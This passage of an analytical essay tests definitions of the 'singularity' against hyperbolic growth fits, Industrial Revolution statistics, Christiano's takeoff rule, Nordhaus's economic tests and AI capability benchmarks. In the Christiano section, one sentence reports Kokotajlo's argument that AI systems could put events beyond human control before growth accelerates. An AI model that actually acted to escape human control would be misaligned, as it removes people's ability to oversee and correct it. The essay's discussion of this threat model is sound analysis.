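Pedersen noticed this problem and threw out the dates at the edge of the range. The final date therefore depends entirely on one series, the papers. When Pedersen removed it, the date jumped to the edge, and removing any other series changed nothing. After a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond, because those scores had never affected it. Copilot had only two data points, and the curve has two adjustable constants for each possible date, so it could fit both points exactly whatever the date.

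Pedersen jokingly concludes that machines are improving steadily while human excitement accelerates, but the data don't support the claim about machines. An MMLU score can't exceed 100 percent, so it can't approach a pole however capable the machines become. Pedersen also took the logarithm of the text-per-dollar figures before fitting them, which turns exponential growth into a straight line.

Even the peak for the papers doesn't show that their number is growing hyperbolically, because a peak shows only that the series bends upwards, and an exponential does that too. Suppose a quantity grows as e^(bt). Near the middle of the data, a hyperbola has the same bend if its pole is 2/b years ahead, or about 2.9 doubling times. So if the number of papers doubled every two years, the search would find a "pole" roughly six years after the middle of the data. Another ten years of the same growth would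 move both the middle and the pole five years later.

This is Kelly's mirage again. Pedersen could have checked for it by also fitting an exponential, or by leaving out the latest years and seeing whether the predicted date changed. With only a few years of data, both checks might be inconclusive. The doomsday paper used two thousand years of data, over which the population's doubling time fell from many centuries to a few decades, so no single exponential can fit it.

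### The four questions for a pole

1. Which past period fails to qualify? If the singularity is the pole, every past period fails, because the pole is a single date in the future. If it is the whole hyperbola leading there, Charlemagne was in it too and the word is as uninformative as it was for the smooth curve. But a hyperbola does let us tell its parts apart, since the doomsday formula gives growth of less than 0.1 percent a year for Charlemagne's time and 1.5 percent for 1960.

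2. What future observation would count against it? For the doomsday equation, a population of 8.3 billion in November 2026 does, and so did the slower growth of the preceding decades. For Roodman's line, world output far below 500 trillion dollars in 2037 would. Pedersen's curve would fail if the number of papers on emergent behaviour levelled off before 2034.

3. Did its author fix the measure and the level in advance? Von Foerster and his colleagues did this better than anyone so far. They published the measure, the formula and the margin of error 66 years before the date. Roodman also published his data and code. The milestone lists are much weaker, because people choose the milestones afterwards. Pedersen decided which series counted only after seeing which one had a peak, although the blog post openly says so.

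4. Does the verdict survive a change of scale? The date of a pole does. If the population goes to infinity on a certain day, so does its logarithm, and the amount of land per person goes to zero on the same day. In fact, on the doomsday formula, land per person falls in almost a straight line, so we could find the date with a ruler. Changing what we measure is another matter. Population gave 2026 and economic output gives 2047, so a forecaster has to say which quantity is supposed to have the pole.

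## The Industrial Revolution and tests based on economic growth

The Industrial Revolution was arguably a lasting change in the growth rate, which is a much more modest event than an infinite population. It was also gradual, and historians disagree about the year it began. If gradual change made a concept empty, "the Industrial Revolution" would be an empty phrase, so it is a good case for checking whether a singularity would be an empty concept just because it was gradual.

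### How historians slowed the Industrial Revolution down

The term "Industrial Revolution" usually refers to Britain between about 1760 and 1830. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates for the whole British economy and concluded that growth had sped up sharply after 1785. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, who at first worked separately, argued that growth had been much slower. *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, by the economic historian Joel Mokyr, compares the estimates. The figures are percentages per year.

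| Period | Income per person, Deane and Cole | Income per person, Crafts | Industrial output, Deane and Cole | Industrial output, Crafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 1760–1800 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 1.24 | 1.96 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.61 | 0.52 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 1830–1870 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 2.9 | no figure |

According to Crafts's figures, income per person grew more slowly in the first forty years of the Industrial Revolution than in the sixty years before it.

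Estimates like these depend heavily on how much weight each industry gets. Cotton output grew about 23-fold between 1770 and 1815, while most other industries grew by between 40 and 200 percent. If all the others had doubled, total output would have grown 3.3-fold if cotton made up 6 percent of industry at the start, and 4.5-fold if it made up 12 percent. Harley thought one of the older indexes had doubled cotton's weight in this way.

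The revision also raised estimates of the size of Britain's economy before the factories. Historians already roughly agreed on its size in the mid-nineteenth century, so slower growth up to then meant that it had started larger. Harley's original paper, *British Industrialization Before 1841*, put industrial growth in the late eighteenth century about a third lower than earlier estimates, which made estimated industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century nearly twice as high. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, calculates that output per person rose by 29 percent between 1760 and 1831 on Crafts's figures, compared with 87 percent on Deane and Cole's. Harley (2019), in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium*, reports that most economic historians now accept the slower growth.

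Mokyr uses simple arithmetic to show why the whole economy was unlikely to accelerate suddenly. Suppose a modern sector makes up 10 percent of the economy and grows by 4 percent a year, while everything else grows by 1 percent. Total growth starts at 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 percent. After fifty years the modern sector is only a third of the economy, and it takes about 74 years to reach half, when total growth is 2.5 percent. National income would therefore have accelerated gradually even if the modern sector had appeared all at once.

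### Was "revolution" the wrong word?

Some historians concluded that the term should be dropped. Rondo Cameron called it a misnomer in 1982 because it described a long, drawn-out process. Jonathan Clark, whom Mokyr quotes, wrote that there had been no industrial revolution and that "historians have been chasing a shadow".

Cameron thought that "revolution" implied a sudden change and that no sudden change had happened. If he was right, the term was inaccurate, but it wasn't empty, because it had to have some content to describe the period wrongly. An empty term would have fitted both the slow growth in Crafts's figures and the fast growth in Deane and Cole's, so nobody would have needed to revise anything.

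Cameron also argued that people living at the time didn't notice a revolution. Mokyr replies that nobody in the Roman Empire thought they were living in "classical antiquity" either, and that some people did notice the Industrial Revolution. The Scottish merchant Patrick Colquhoun wrote in 1814 that nobody could contemplate the last thirty years of British manufacturing "without wonder and astonishment". Novelists and economists were less struck by it, partly because the new factories were concentrated in a few regions. Jane Austen, for example, lived mostly in the south, where there were few of them.

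Berg and Hudson (1990), in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*, defended the term in two ways. They first argued that the new figures were too unreliable to support such a confident revision. Crafts had to estimate how many people worked in each part of the economy, and the historian who had compiled the occupational figures warned that even those for the large groups might be out by as much as 60 percent. The main source was burial records, which contained little about the jobs of women and children, a growing part of the industrial workforce. The sample of industries left out chemicals, engineering and much metalworking. For services before 1801, Crafts assumed growth in line with population, so his estimates could not show any improvement in banking or retailing.

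Poor data can't show that growth was fast. Berg and Hudson's argument requires the errors to understate growth, and they gave reason to think that the errors do, since small new firms tend to leave few records. But their case would be stronger with an alternative estimate of growth.

Their second, better argument was that Crafts and others had "mis-specified their subject" by looking for the revolution in national growth rates. Papermakers brought in machines while their output grew slowly, and coal mining expanded with men still cutting by hand, so output is a poor guide to how much an industry has changed. Berg and Hudson pointed instead to new techniques and forms of organization, the employment of women and children, the specialization of whole regions, and rapid population growth. Crafts and Harley accepted such changes, writing in 1992 that there had been a genuine industrial revolution,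 visible in Britain's economic and social structure, even though its early effect on growth was modest.

So both sides could accept that factories transformed Lancashire while national income per person rose slowly. Their remaining disagreement was largely about which measure "revolution" should refer to.

### Looking for a break in the series

Economists can look for a change in growth with a structural-break test. They plot the logarithm of output, so that the slope of the line is the growth rate. Then they compare two descriptions of the data. In the simpler one, growth has the same slope β throughout. In the other, the slope is β up to some year *T* and β + γ afterwards:

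log output = α + βt + γ·max(0, t − T) + error.

The test asks whether γ differs from zero by more than chance would explain. This is a test for a kink.

Such tests can go wrong in at least two ways. Someone who tries every possible year will probably find one that looks good by luck, so a date found by searching needs stronger evidence than a date chosen beforehand. And bad years tend to come in runs, which can make a random slump look like a new trend.

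In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2017) fitted lines like these to annual estimates from 1270 to 1913, which cover England at first and later Britain and the United Kingdom. They found the following growth rates for output per person.

| Years | Growth per year | 95 percent range | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1663 | 0.03% | 0.00–0.06% | about 2,300 years |
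| 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 0.68–1.00% | 83 years |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 0.21–0.33% | 257 years |
| After 1822 | 1.03% | 0.97–1.09% | 67 years |

Growth in total output rose from 0.60 percent a year before 1781 to 2.04 percent afterwards, and growth in industrial output rose from 0.67 to 2.66 percent. Total output could speed up forty years before output per person because the population was also growing quickly. Patents, which Mokyr cites as evidence of a technological break, turned upwards even earlier, in the late 1750s.

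Crafts and Mills chose these years by eye rather than with a formal test. They started from other historians' account, then checked that nearby years fitted less well. They thought automatic methods were still too undeveloped for data like theirs. An earlier team imposed two breaks on a longer series running to 2011 and found them in 1582 and 1853.

The narrow ranges in the table also depend on assuming that the trend is a straight line between breaks. When Crafts and Mills fitted a flexible curve instead, the uncertainty was so large that no difference in growth between periods was statistically significant at the usual level. For total output after 1781, they preferred a curve in which growth rises to a peak of 2.27 percent in 1857 and then declines. The evidence that growth changed is therefore much better than the evidence that it changed in any particular year.

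### What the name still excludes

Mokyr says the Industrial Revolution deserves its name because its technological progress didn't fade away, and the economy moved permanently onto a different path. This criterion doesn't require an exact starting date, and it excludes several periods that might otherwise seem to qualify.

The Black Death killed nearly half of England's population. Crafts and Mills estimate that it left output per person 36 percent higher. Total output fell by 27 percent. Output per person grew by 0.03 percent a year both before and after the plague, so its level jumped without a change in its growth rate.

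The late seventeenth century is harder to exclude. Output per person grew almost as fast then as it did after 1822, so anyone who defined the Industrial Revolution by that growth rate alone would have to include the earlier period too. It doesn't qualify because its growth faded after 1707.

The same criterion also works outside Britain, in the Netherlands. Wrigley reports that about a third of the Dutch population lived in towns by 1700, a larger share than England had a century later. An observer in 1700 could reasonably have thought that the Dutch were having the industrial revolution, but their economy then "trod water" and the urban share fell.

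The Industrial Revolution was gradual and has no agreed first year, but the term still excludes fifteenth-century England and eighteenth-century Holland, so a concept can describe a gradual change without being empty.

However, we can be sure that a change meets this criterion only in hindsight, because the criterion requires the change to be permanent. Mokyr points out that in 1815 nobody could tell whether the progress in manufacturing would last. Altman's claim that we are in the singularity now has the same problem.

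### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson uses "singularity" for both the Industrial Revolution and the beginning of farming. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes two million years of world output as three long periods of roughly exponential growth. Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives the doubling times.

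| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |

The first figure comes from population. In Hanson's account, the number of our ancestors grew from about 10,000 to 4 million over two million years, which is between eight and nine doublings.

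In a 2016 interview, Fox Business' *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests About the Next*, Hanson said that in the transitions to both farming and industry, the new economy was doubling at least fifty times faster within the time the old one took to double. The switch to industry was smoother. He attributes this to industry complementing farming, whereas farming had replaced hunting. When people need both food and factory goods, slow growth in one holds back total growth, much as in Mokyr's two-sector example.

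Critics compared Hanson's use of "singularity" to Humpty Dumpty's use of words. If farming and steam engines count as singularities, someone might add printing, electricity and the smartphone, until every generation has one.

Hanson's rule doesn't allow this. He says that fire, writing, computers and plastics don't qualify, because the growth rate stayed much the same after people invented them. By his count, the economy has doubled 26 times since our ancestors began hunting and gathering, but has changed modes only twice. The two transitions took a few thousand years out of two million. By the earlier measure of information, learning that a randomly chosen year falls in one of them provides about nine bits.

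Two cases can give a word meaning, but they can't establish a law. Brian Holtz objected in a LessWrong comment that people call these transitions "phase shifts" to convince themselves that a simple underlying process is at work. Hanson suggests two earlier modes, the growth of animal brains and of the universe, but he calls them very speculative, and it isn't obvious that brain size and factory output belong on the same graph.

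Hanson wrote in 2008 that if the next transition resembles the last two, world output will soon afterwards double every week to month. His own numbers don't quite give this, since 15 years divided by 250 is three weeks and 15 years divided by 60 is three months. The forecast fits better with his 2004 estimate, in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, that the industrial economy was still speeding up towards a doubling time of six years, or growth of about 12 percent a year. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in 23 years, so the economy has moved away from his six-year figure.

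Hanson's blog post *Testing My Growth Model* says that the change should come "within a century or so" and take less than five years to reach the point where the economy doubles every month. The predicted speed is precise enough that nobody could mistake ordinary growth for it. The deadline is less useful because most of the post's readers won't live long enough to check it.

### A singularity that ended in 1918

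The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes a similar argument for a different reason. In a short 2010 blog post, he wrote that the singularity has already happened, that we call it the Industrial Revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that it "was over by the close of 1918". He finds in that period each of the features that people expect of the singularity. Technology grew exponentially, in ways that even brilliant forecasters failed to predict. Railways and telegraphs overcame old limits of distance. He also counts markets and bureaucracies as vast, inhuman systems for processing information.

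Shalizi was partly teasing science-fiction writers for placing in the future something he thought was plainly visible in the past. But unlike Altman's smooth curve, the period he describes has a beginning and an end, so his claim excludes both 1700 and 1950.

Shalizi's post is less convincing as an interpretation of what Vinge or Good meant. Neither would have counted a government office as an intelligence greater than any human's just because it handles more paperwork than one person could. Shalizi also chose his features after looking at the nineteenth century, and someone could draw up a different list from the same literature that the century would not fit. The post is most effective against broad definitions. If the singularity is any event that radically changes human civilization, as in Eden and colleagues' definition, then one has already happened.

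### One curve or several?

Hanson's separate modes and the hyperbolas of the previous section differ on growth before the Industrial Revolution. On a hyperbola, growth was already speeding up in the Middle Ages, whereas in Hanson's account the growth rate was roughly constant from the spread of farming until industry began.

At first sight, the figures support the hyperbola. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output took, beginning in the year 1. The first took about 1,000 years, and the next four took 600, 200, 100 and 40. The 600-year doubling ended in 1570, long before Watt's steam engine.

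Ben Garfinkel examined this evidence in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He concluded that the case for one smooth hyperbola was weak. Growth clearly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but the apparent acceleration over the preceding millennia rests on population figures that are often little better than guesses. He found a few large, separate accelerations at least as plausible.

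An error by a factor of two in the older figures is enough to turn the early acceleration into a slowdown, and an error of that size is quite possible for the Roman period. If true output in the year 1 was only half the estimate, output quadrupled by the year 1000, doubling every 500 years on average. The next doubling took nearly 600 years.

Better statistics can't fully make up for this. In a comment under the post, Roodman pointed out that if a model is just a curve plus an error, and nobody says how the errors behave, then every curve fits. Anyone could propose the Manhattan skyline, his example, as the true path of world population and call every mismatch an error. To exclude the skyline, a modeller has to say beforehand how large the errors can be and how long they can last. Roodman did this in his own model, which took many pages of equations, but he still doubted that the mathematics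 gave much more insight than verbal argument when the data were so bad.

The recent data are much better, but they don't fit the hyperbola well. The later doublings in Christiano's list took 40, 20, 15, 20 and more than 20 years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century fell far behind the long-run trend. Growth has been steady since 1950, as Hanson's account predicts within a mode, but a permanent slowdown would look the same.

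Which model is right affects how much warning people might get before growth next accelerates. Growth might climb again over decades, with plenty of warning, if output has followed a hyperbola that has only paused, whereas the figures could look normal until shortly before the next transition if history is a series of growth modes.

### Christiano's four-year rule

In a 2018 essay, Christiano distinguished a slow AI takeoff from a fast one by how quickly world output doubles. The takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 2^(1/4) − 1, or about 19 percent a year. He expected a slow takeoff because very powerful AI should arrive before incredibly powerful AI, and should already be speeding up the economy by then.

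The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise the rule would be empty, since any four years of growth that end with a one-year doubling also contain a doubling.

Suppose growth runs at 3 percent and then at 10, 20, 25, 30, 50 and 110 percent in successive years. Over the four years at 10 to 30 percent, output grows by a factor of 1.10 × 1.20 × 1.25 × 1.30, or about 2.1, so the takeoff is slow. If growth goes straight from 3 percent to 110 percent, output grows only about 13 percent in the four years before it doubles, and the takeoff is fast.

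"Slow" is relative here. The fastest doubling on Christiano's list took 15 years, or just under 5 percent growth a year, and a slow takeoff would be about four times faster. It could still be continuous, with no sharp change from one year to the next, and anyone with the output figures could check whether the forecast was wrong.

A smooth curve can also fail the rule. On a hyperbola of the form dx/dt = kx^(1+a), a full four-year doubling ends before the first one-year doubling starts only if *a* is 2 or less. Roodman's estimate was 0.55, so his curve would give a slow takeoff, with about five and a half years between the two doublings. With *a* at 3, the curve would be just as smooth but the takeoff would be fast. Christiano's forecast is therefore a stronger claim than that the curve will have no break.

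World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, or less than 13 percent in four years, so neither kind of takeoff is under way by this measure. But Mokyr's arithmetic is a reason not to conclude much from that. If an AI sector made up 1 percent of the world economy and doubled every year while everything else grew by 3 percent, total growth would be only 4 percent in the first year but 24 percent in the sixth.

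A more serious objection is that output might be the wrong thing to watch. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that AI systems could put events beyond human control before they raised economic growth much. If so, the rule would still classify the takeoff correctly, but too late to serve as a warning.

### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that would appear earlier in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he released as a working paper in 2015 and published in a journal in 2021. He suggested growth above 20 percent a year as a marker for the singularity, close to Christiano's 19 percent, and asked whether the American economy was moving towards it.

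In his model, growth depends on how easily firms can replace workers with machines. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If capital becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, firms use about σ percent more of it per worker, so their spending on capital relative to labour changes by about (σ − 1) percent. When σ is above 1, a growing share of income goes to computers as they get cheaper. Firms can reinvest that income in more computers, and growth speeds up. When σ is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck, and cheaper computing adds less and less to growth.

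The same reasoning applies to shoppers. Growth can speed up if they spend a rising share of their money on the goods improving fastest, but not if they buy a cheaper computer and spend the savings on haircuts.

These are the main signs he looked for:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on the goods that improve fastest | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
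| Wage growth speeds up | No |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Yes, slowly |
| Computers and software make up a rising share of capital | Yes, slowly |

Even the two favourable trends were so slow that, if they continued, the singularity would be around a century away. He concluded that it was not near.

His data stop in the 2010s, before the current AI boom. American productivity has grown faster since then, by over 2 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, but that is close to its average since 1947. Labour's share of business income fell in 2025 to about its lowest level since 1947, so capital's share has continued to rise. Heavy spending on data centres has presumably pushed up the last item in the table too. These changes strengthen the two signs that were already positive but don't yet reverse any of the others.

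Each sign alone is weaker evidence than the growth rate. Capital's share, for example, can rise because house prices or monopoly profits go up, even if computers play no part. Nordhaus therefore needed several signs, and a change in only one of them isn't convincing evidence.

### The growth tests under the four questions

1. Which past period fails to qualify? For Christiano and Nordhaus, all of them, because world output has never doubled in four years or grown by 20 percent in one. Hanson's rule admits two transitions and excludes the rest of history, including the whole computer age so far. Shalizi's long nineteenth century excludes the years on either side of it.

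2. What future observation would count against it? A one-year doubling of world output with no earlier four-year doubling would refute Christiano's forecast of a slow takeoff. His rule has no deadline, however, so if output never doubles in a year, there will be no takeoff to classify. Growth of 20 percent within the next decade or two would show that Nordhaus was wrong to think the singularity distant. Hanson would be wrong if the early twenty-second century arrived with the economy still doubling every twenty years.

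3. Did its author fix the measure and the level in advance? Christiano did, and with only two numbers. Nordhaus published his signs together with the results, but anyone can now apply them to new data. Hanson arrived at his factor of fifty by looking at the two transitions it was meant to describe, so it tests only the next one. The historians never settled on a measure for the Industrial Revolution, which is why they could agree on so many of the facts and still argue about the name.

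4. Does the verdict survive a change of scale? A doubling is a doubling in dollars or pounds, and on any axis. Changing the measure can move the date, as it does for Britain, where total output bends in 1781 and output per person in 1822. Prices could cause similar trouble in a takeoff. If AI services became a thousand times cheaper while people used a thousand times more of them, statisticians who valued them at the old prices would record enormous growth, and statisticians who used the new prices would record much less. Christiano's rule would be safer if it named the price index as well.

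## Sudden jumps in what AI systems can do

If economic output would change too late to serve as a warning, we could look for a sudden jump in what AI systems can do. Under one proposal, a singularity requires such a jump. This would answer the complaint about smooth curves, because a smooth curve would no longer qualify as a singularity. But we would have to specify which abilities must jump and by how much.

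### Measuring a jump in years

In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. Suppose a record had been rising by 2 units a year and reached 600 five years ago, and a new invention now raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress, but only five years have passed, so the invention arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals at least ten years of progress and large if it equals at least a hundred.

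Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, are a real example of a sudden jump. They work only when very cold, and the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted had been rising by about 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new compound raised the record from about 35 degrees above absolute zero to about 93. At the old rate, that 58-degree rise would have taken 141 years. The new compound could also be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 degrees and is much cheaper than liquid helium. After that, the record rose faster than before, by 5.7 degrees a year.

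AI Impacts examined 38 trends, including bridge lengths, book production and chess programs. Twenty had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had one equal to a hundred or more. These figures probably overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. Some of the jumps may also come from patchy records. For example, two early cotton gins each seem to be over a thousand years ahead of the trend, perhaps only because we know so little about the machines before them.

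AI Impacts found ten jumps that clearly broke with a well-established trend and were each equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Even in this sample, which favoured finding jumps, only about one new data point in seventy was a jump of that kind. AI Impacts writes in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that it has found no convincing argument that a large jump is more likely in AI than in other technologies, though it considers the question open.

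Neither of the two AI trends in the sample had a jump equal to even ten years of progress. Chess programs improved from 1984 to 2018 without such a jump. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the boom in neural networks, didn't produce one either, although AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

Sudden jumps and important changes don't always coincide. Argon flashes put the brightness of artificial lights about a thousand years ahead of the earlier trend, yet few people have heard of them. Although penicillin was important, it didn't put the reduction in American syphilis deaths ten years ahead of its earlier trend.

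The size of a jump also depends on the trend we compare it with and on what we measure. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if we expect ships to grow exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if we expect hyperbolic growth. Nuclear weapons were about seven thousand years ahead in energy per kilogram, but it isn't clear that they were any advance in energy per dollar.

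### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave researchers a reason to expect sudden jumps in what AI systems can do. It defined an ability as emergent if larger language models have it and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these sudden gains were a "mirage" created by the scoring. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

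| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A researcher who looks only at the right-hand column sees models suddenly gain the ability to do the task. The left-hand column shows steady improvement, which someone could have extrapolated.

The gains are still important, even though this makes them less mysterious. A ten-digit phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, so someone who wants to make calls should care about the right-hand column. The telephone network requires all ten digits to be correct, and that threshold doesn't depend on how researchers score the model.

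Changing the score doesn't remove every sudden gain. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, can't solve without a minimum number of layers. The task is a good counterexample to the claim that emergence is always an artifact of scoring, but a weaker example of unpredictability, because someone who knew the minimum could predict which models could learn it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, also finds that some jumps remain under continuous scores.

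Even a real jump of this kind is a jump between model sizes, which isn't the same as a jump in time. If developers gradually build larger models, an ability that needs 40 layers will arrive when they reach 40 layers, and the best systems just before and after that may be very similar in other respects.

### Two measures of the same months

A similar problem came up in 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve. When the test came out in March, the best AI model scored about 0.5 percent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the same standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calling Astra a "meaningful step change".

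The rise was less abrupt than it looks from those two numbers, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 percent in late July. From March to July the best score rose by about 7.4 points a month. Astra then added 32.5 points in about six weeks, which would have taken 4.4 months at the earlier rate. By AI Impacts' method, Astra's score therefore came roughly three months early.

An exponential baseline gives the opposite result. The best score had been doubling about every three weeks. At that rate, it would have doubled twice more by September, to an impossible 120 percent. Astra doubled it only once, which put it almost three weeks behind the trend.

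The method works especially poorly for tests on which machines start with scores near zero. If the best score had stayed at zero for years, the past rate of progress would be zero, so a single correct answer would count as infinitely many years early.

The scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize reports that Astra's score rose to 99.9 percent with a harness that let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7 percent with this harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". Many news reports, including one by TNW, compared the 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness.

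OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that Sol did much better with a different harness. Strands Agents, which makes such software, claims to have scored 99.95 percent with Opus 5. If that is right, a model from July could already do nearly everything Astra did in September, and much of the apparent progress came from the software around the models.

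The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a much smaller jump over the same summer. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into this single scale. Claude Fable 5 took the lead on 9 June with a score of 162.5, and Astra raised the top score to 167 on 3 September. At the trend rate of 15 points a year, the top score would have risen about 3.5 points in those 86 days. It rose 4.5, which put Astra three to four weeks ahead of trend.

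Even that small lead is uncertain, because the two scores come from different editions of the index, and a model's score can change slightly between editions. OpenAI's o1 model gained 0.4 points between two earlier editions, equivalent to about ten days of progress. Epoch's trend line, fitted before it had a score for Astra, gave 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90 percent range from 162.0 to 170.8. A score of 167 is well inside that range.

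Both measures can be right, because a steady rise in general ability can produce a sudden rise on a single test. Epoch uses a formula of this kind for a separate index of mathematical ability:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. If *a* is 1, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.5 percent to 62.7 percent when ability rises by 5.8 points. At 14 points a year, that takes five months, about the time between the release of ARC-AGI-3 and the release of Astra. The value of *a* is invented, so the match is a coincidence. An index that combines many tests rises more smoothly because the tests become solvable at different times.

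However, a steady rise in Epoch's index doesn't prove that progress is steady. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ. Going from an IQ of 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130, and the spacing between models on the index likewise depends on the assumptions in its formula.

### The kink of April 2024

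Astra caused no obvious break in the index, but Epoch had already found one in 2024, using the same kind of bent line that Crafts and Mills fitted to British output.

Epoch AI kept the 17 of 149 models that had set a new record. It tried 5,000 possible dates for a change in the trend's slope and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it.

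Adding a bend can only improve the fit, so Epoch used two standard measures that penalize extra constants. The bent line scored better than a straight one by a factor of 13.5 on the first measure and 5.7 on the second. When Epoch repeatedly drew random samples from its data and fitted both lines to each, the bent line scored better in 80 to 90 percent of the samples.

This is fairly good evidence that progress sped up, but the date is quite uncertain. The 90 percent range is March 2023 to August 2024 for the bend and 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. Epoch didn't compare the bent line with a smooth exponential, which would also have got steeper. In its account of how it built the index, Epoch says that real accelerations might be more continuous than a single-breakpoint model allows.

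People usually attribute the speed-up to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. But OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the best-fitting date for the speed-up.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a better test, fitting eight kinds of curve to the early data and checking how well each predicted the later data. On three of four measures, two separate lines described the data best, with reasoning models starting higher than other models and improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models have only five attempts to solve, showed no acceleration. The other three rely mainly on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training.

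One of the eight curves was a hyperbola, but several of the upward-bending curves did about equally well, so these results are no reason to expect a pole.

Epoch's later trend lines put reasoning models at 137.3 on 12 September 2024 and other models at about 132.6. The line for other models was rising by 6.4 points a year, so the 4.7-point gap equaled about nine months of earlier progress. The 2024 jump is real if Epoch's description is right, but it is less than a tenth of AI Impacts' minimum for a moderate jump.

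A ten-year jump is a very demanding standard on this index. The best score rose by about 41 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Astra in September 2026. At the old rate, that rise would have taken six to seven years, so it wouldn't have counted as a ten-year jump even if it had all happened overnight.

### Why METR's time horizons don't settle it

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has a measure that is easier to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If a model completes half of the tasks that take people an hour, its horizon is one hour. The paper found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

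To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs both tasks that are easy for the model and tasks that are too hard for it. By early 2026 it was running short of hard ones. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January suite took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026), and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader from two months earlier. This looked like a sudden acceleration, but the range of uncertainty ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is a factor of 13, or 3.7 doublings, which equals about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. A range that wide could easily hide a jump the size of the one in 2024, or make noise look like one.

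The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR (2026) suggested that correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, but couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 percent. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks, and METR (2026) puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

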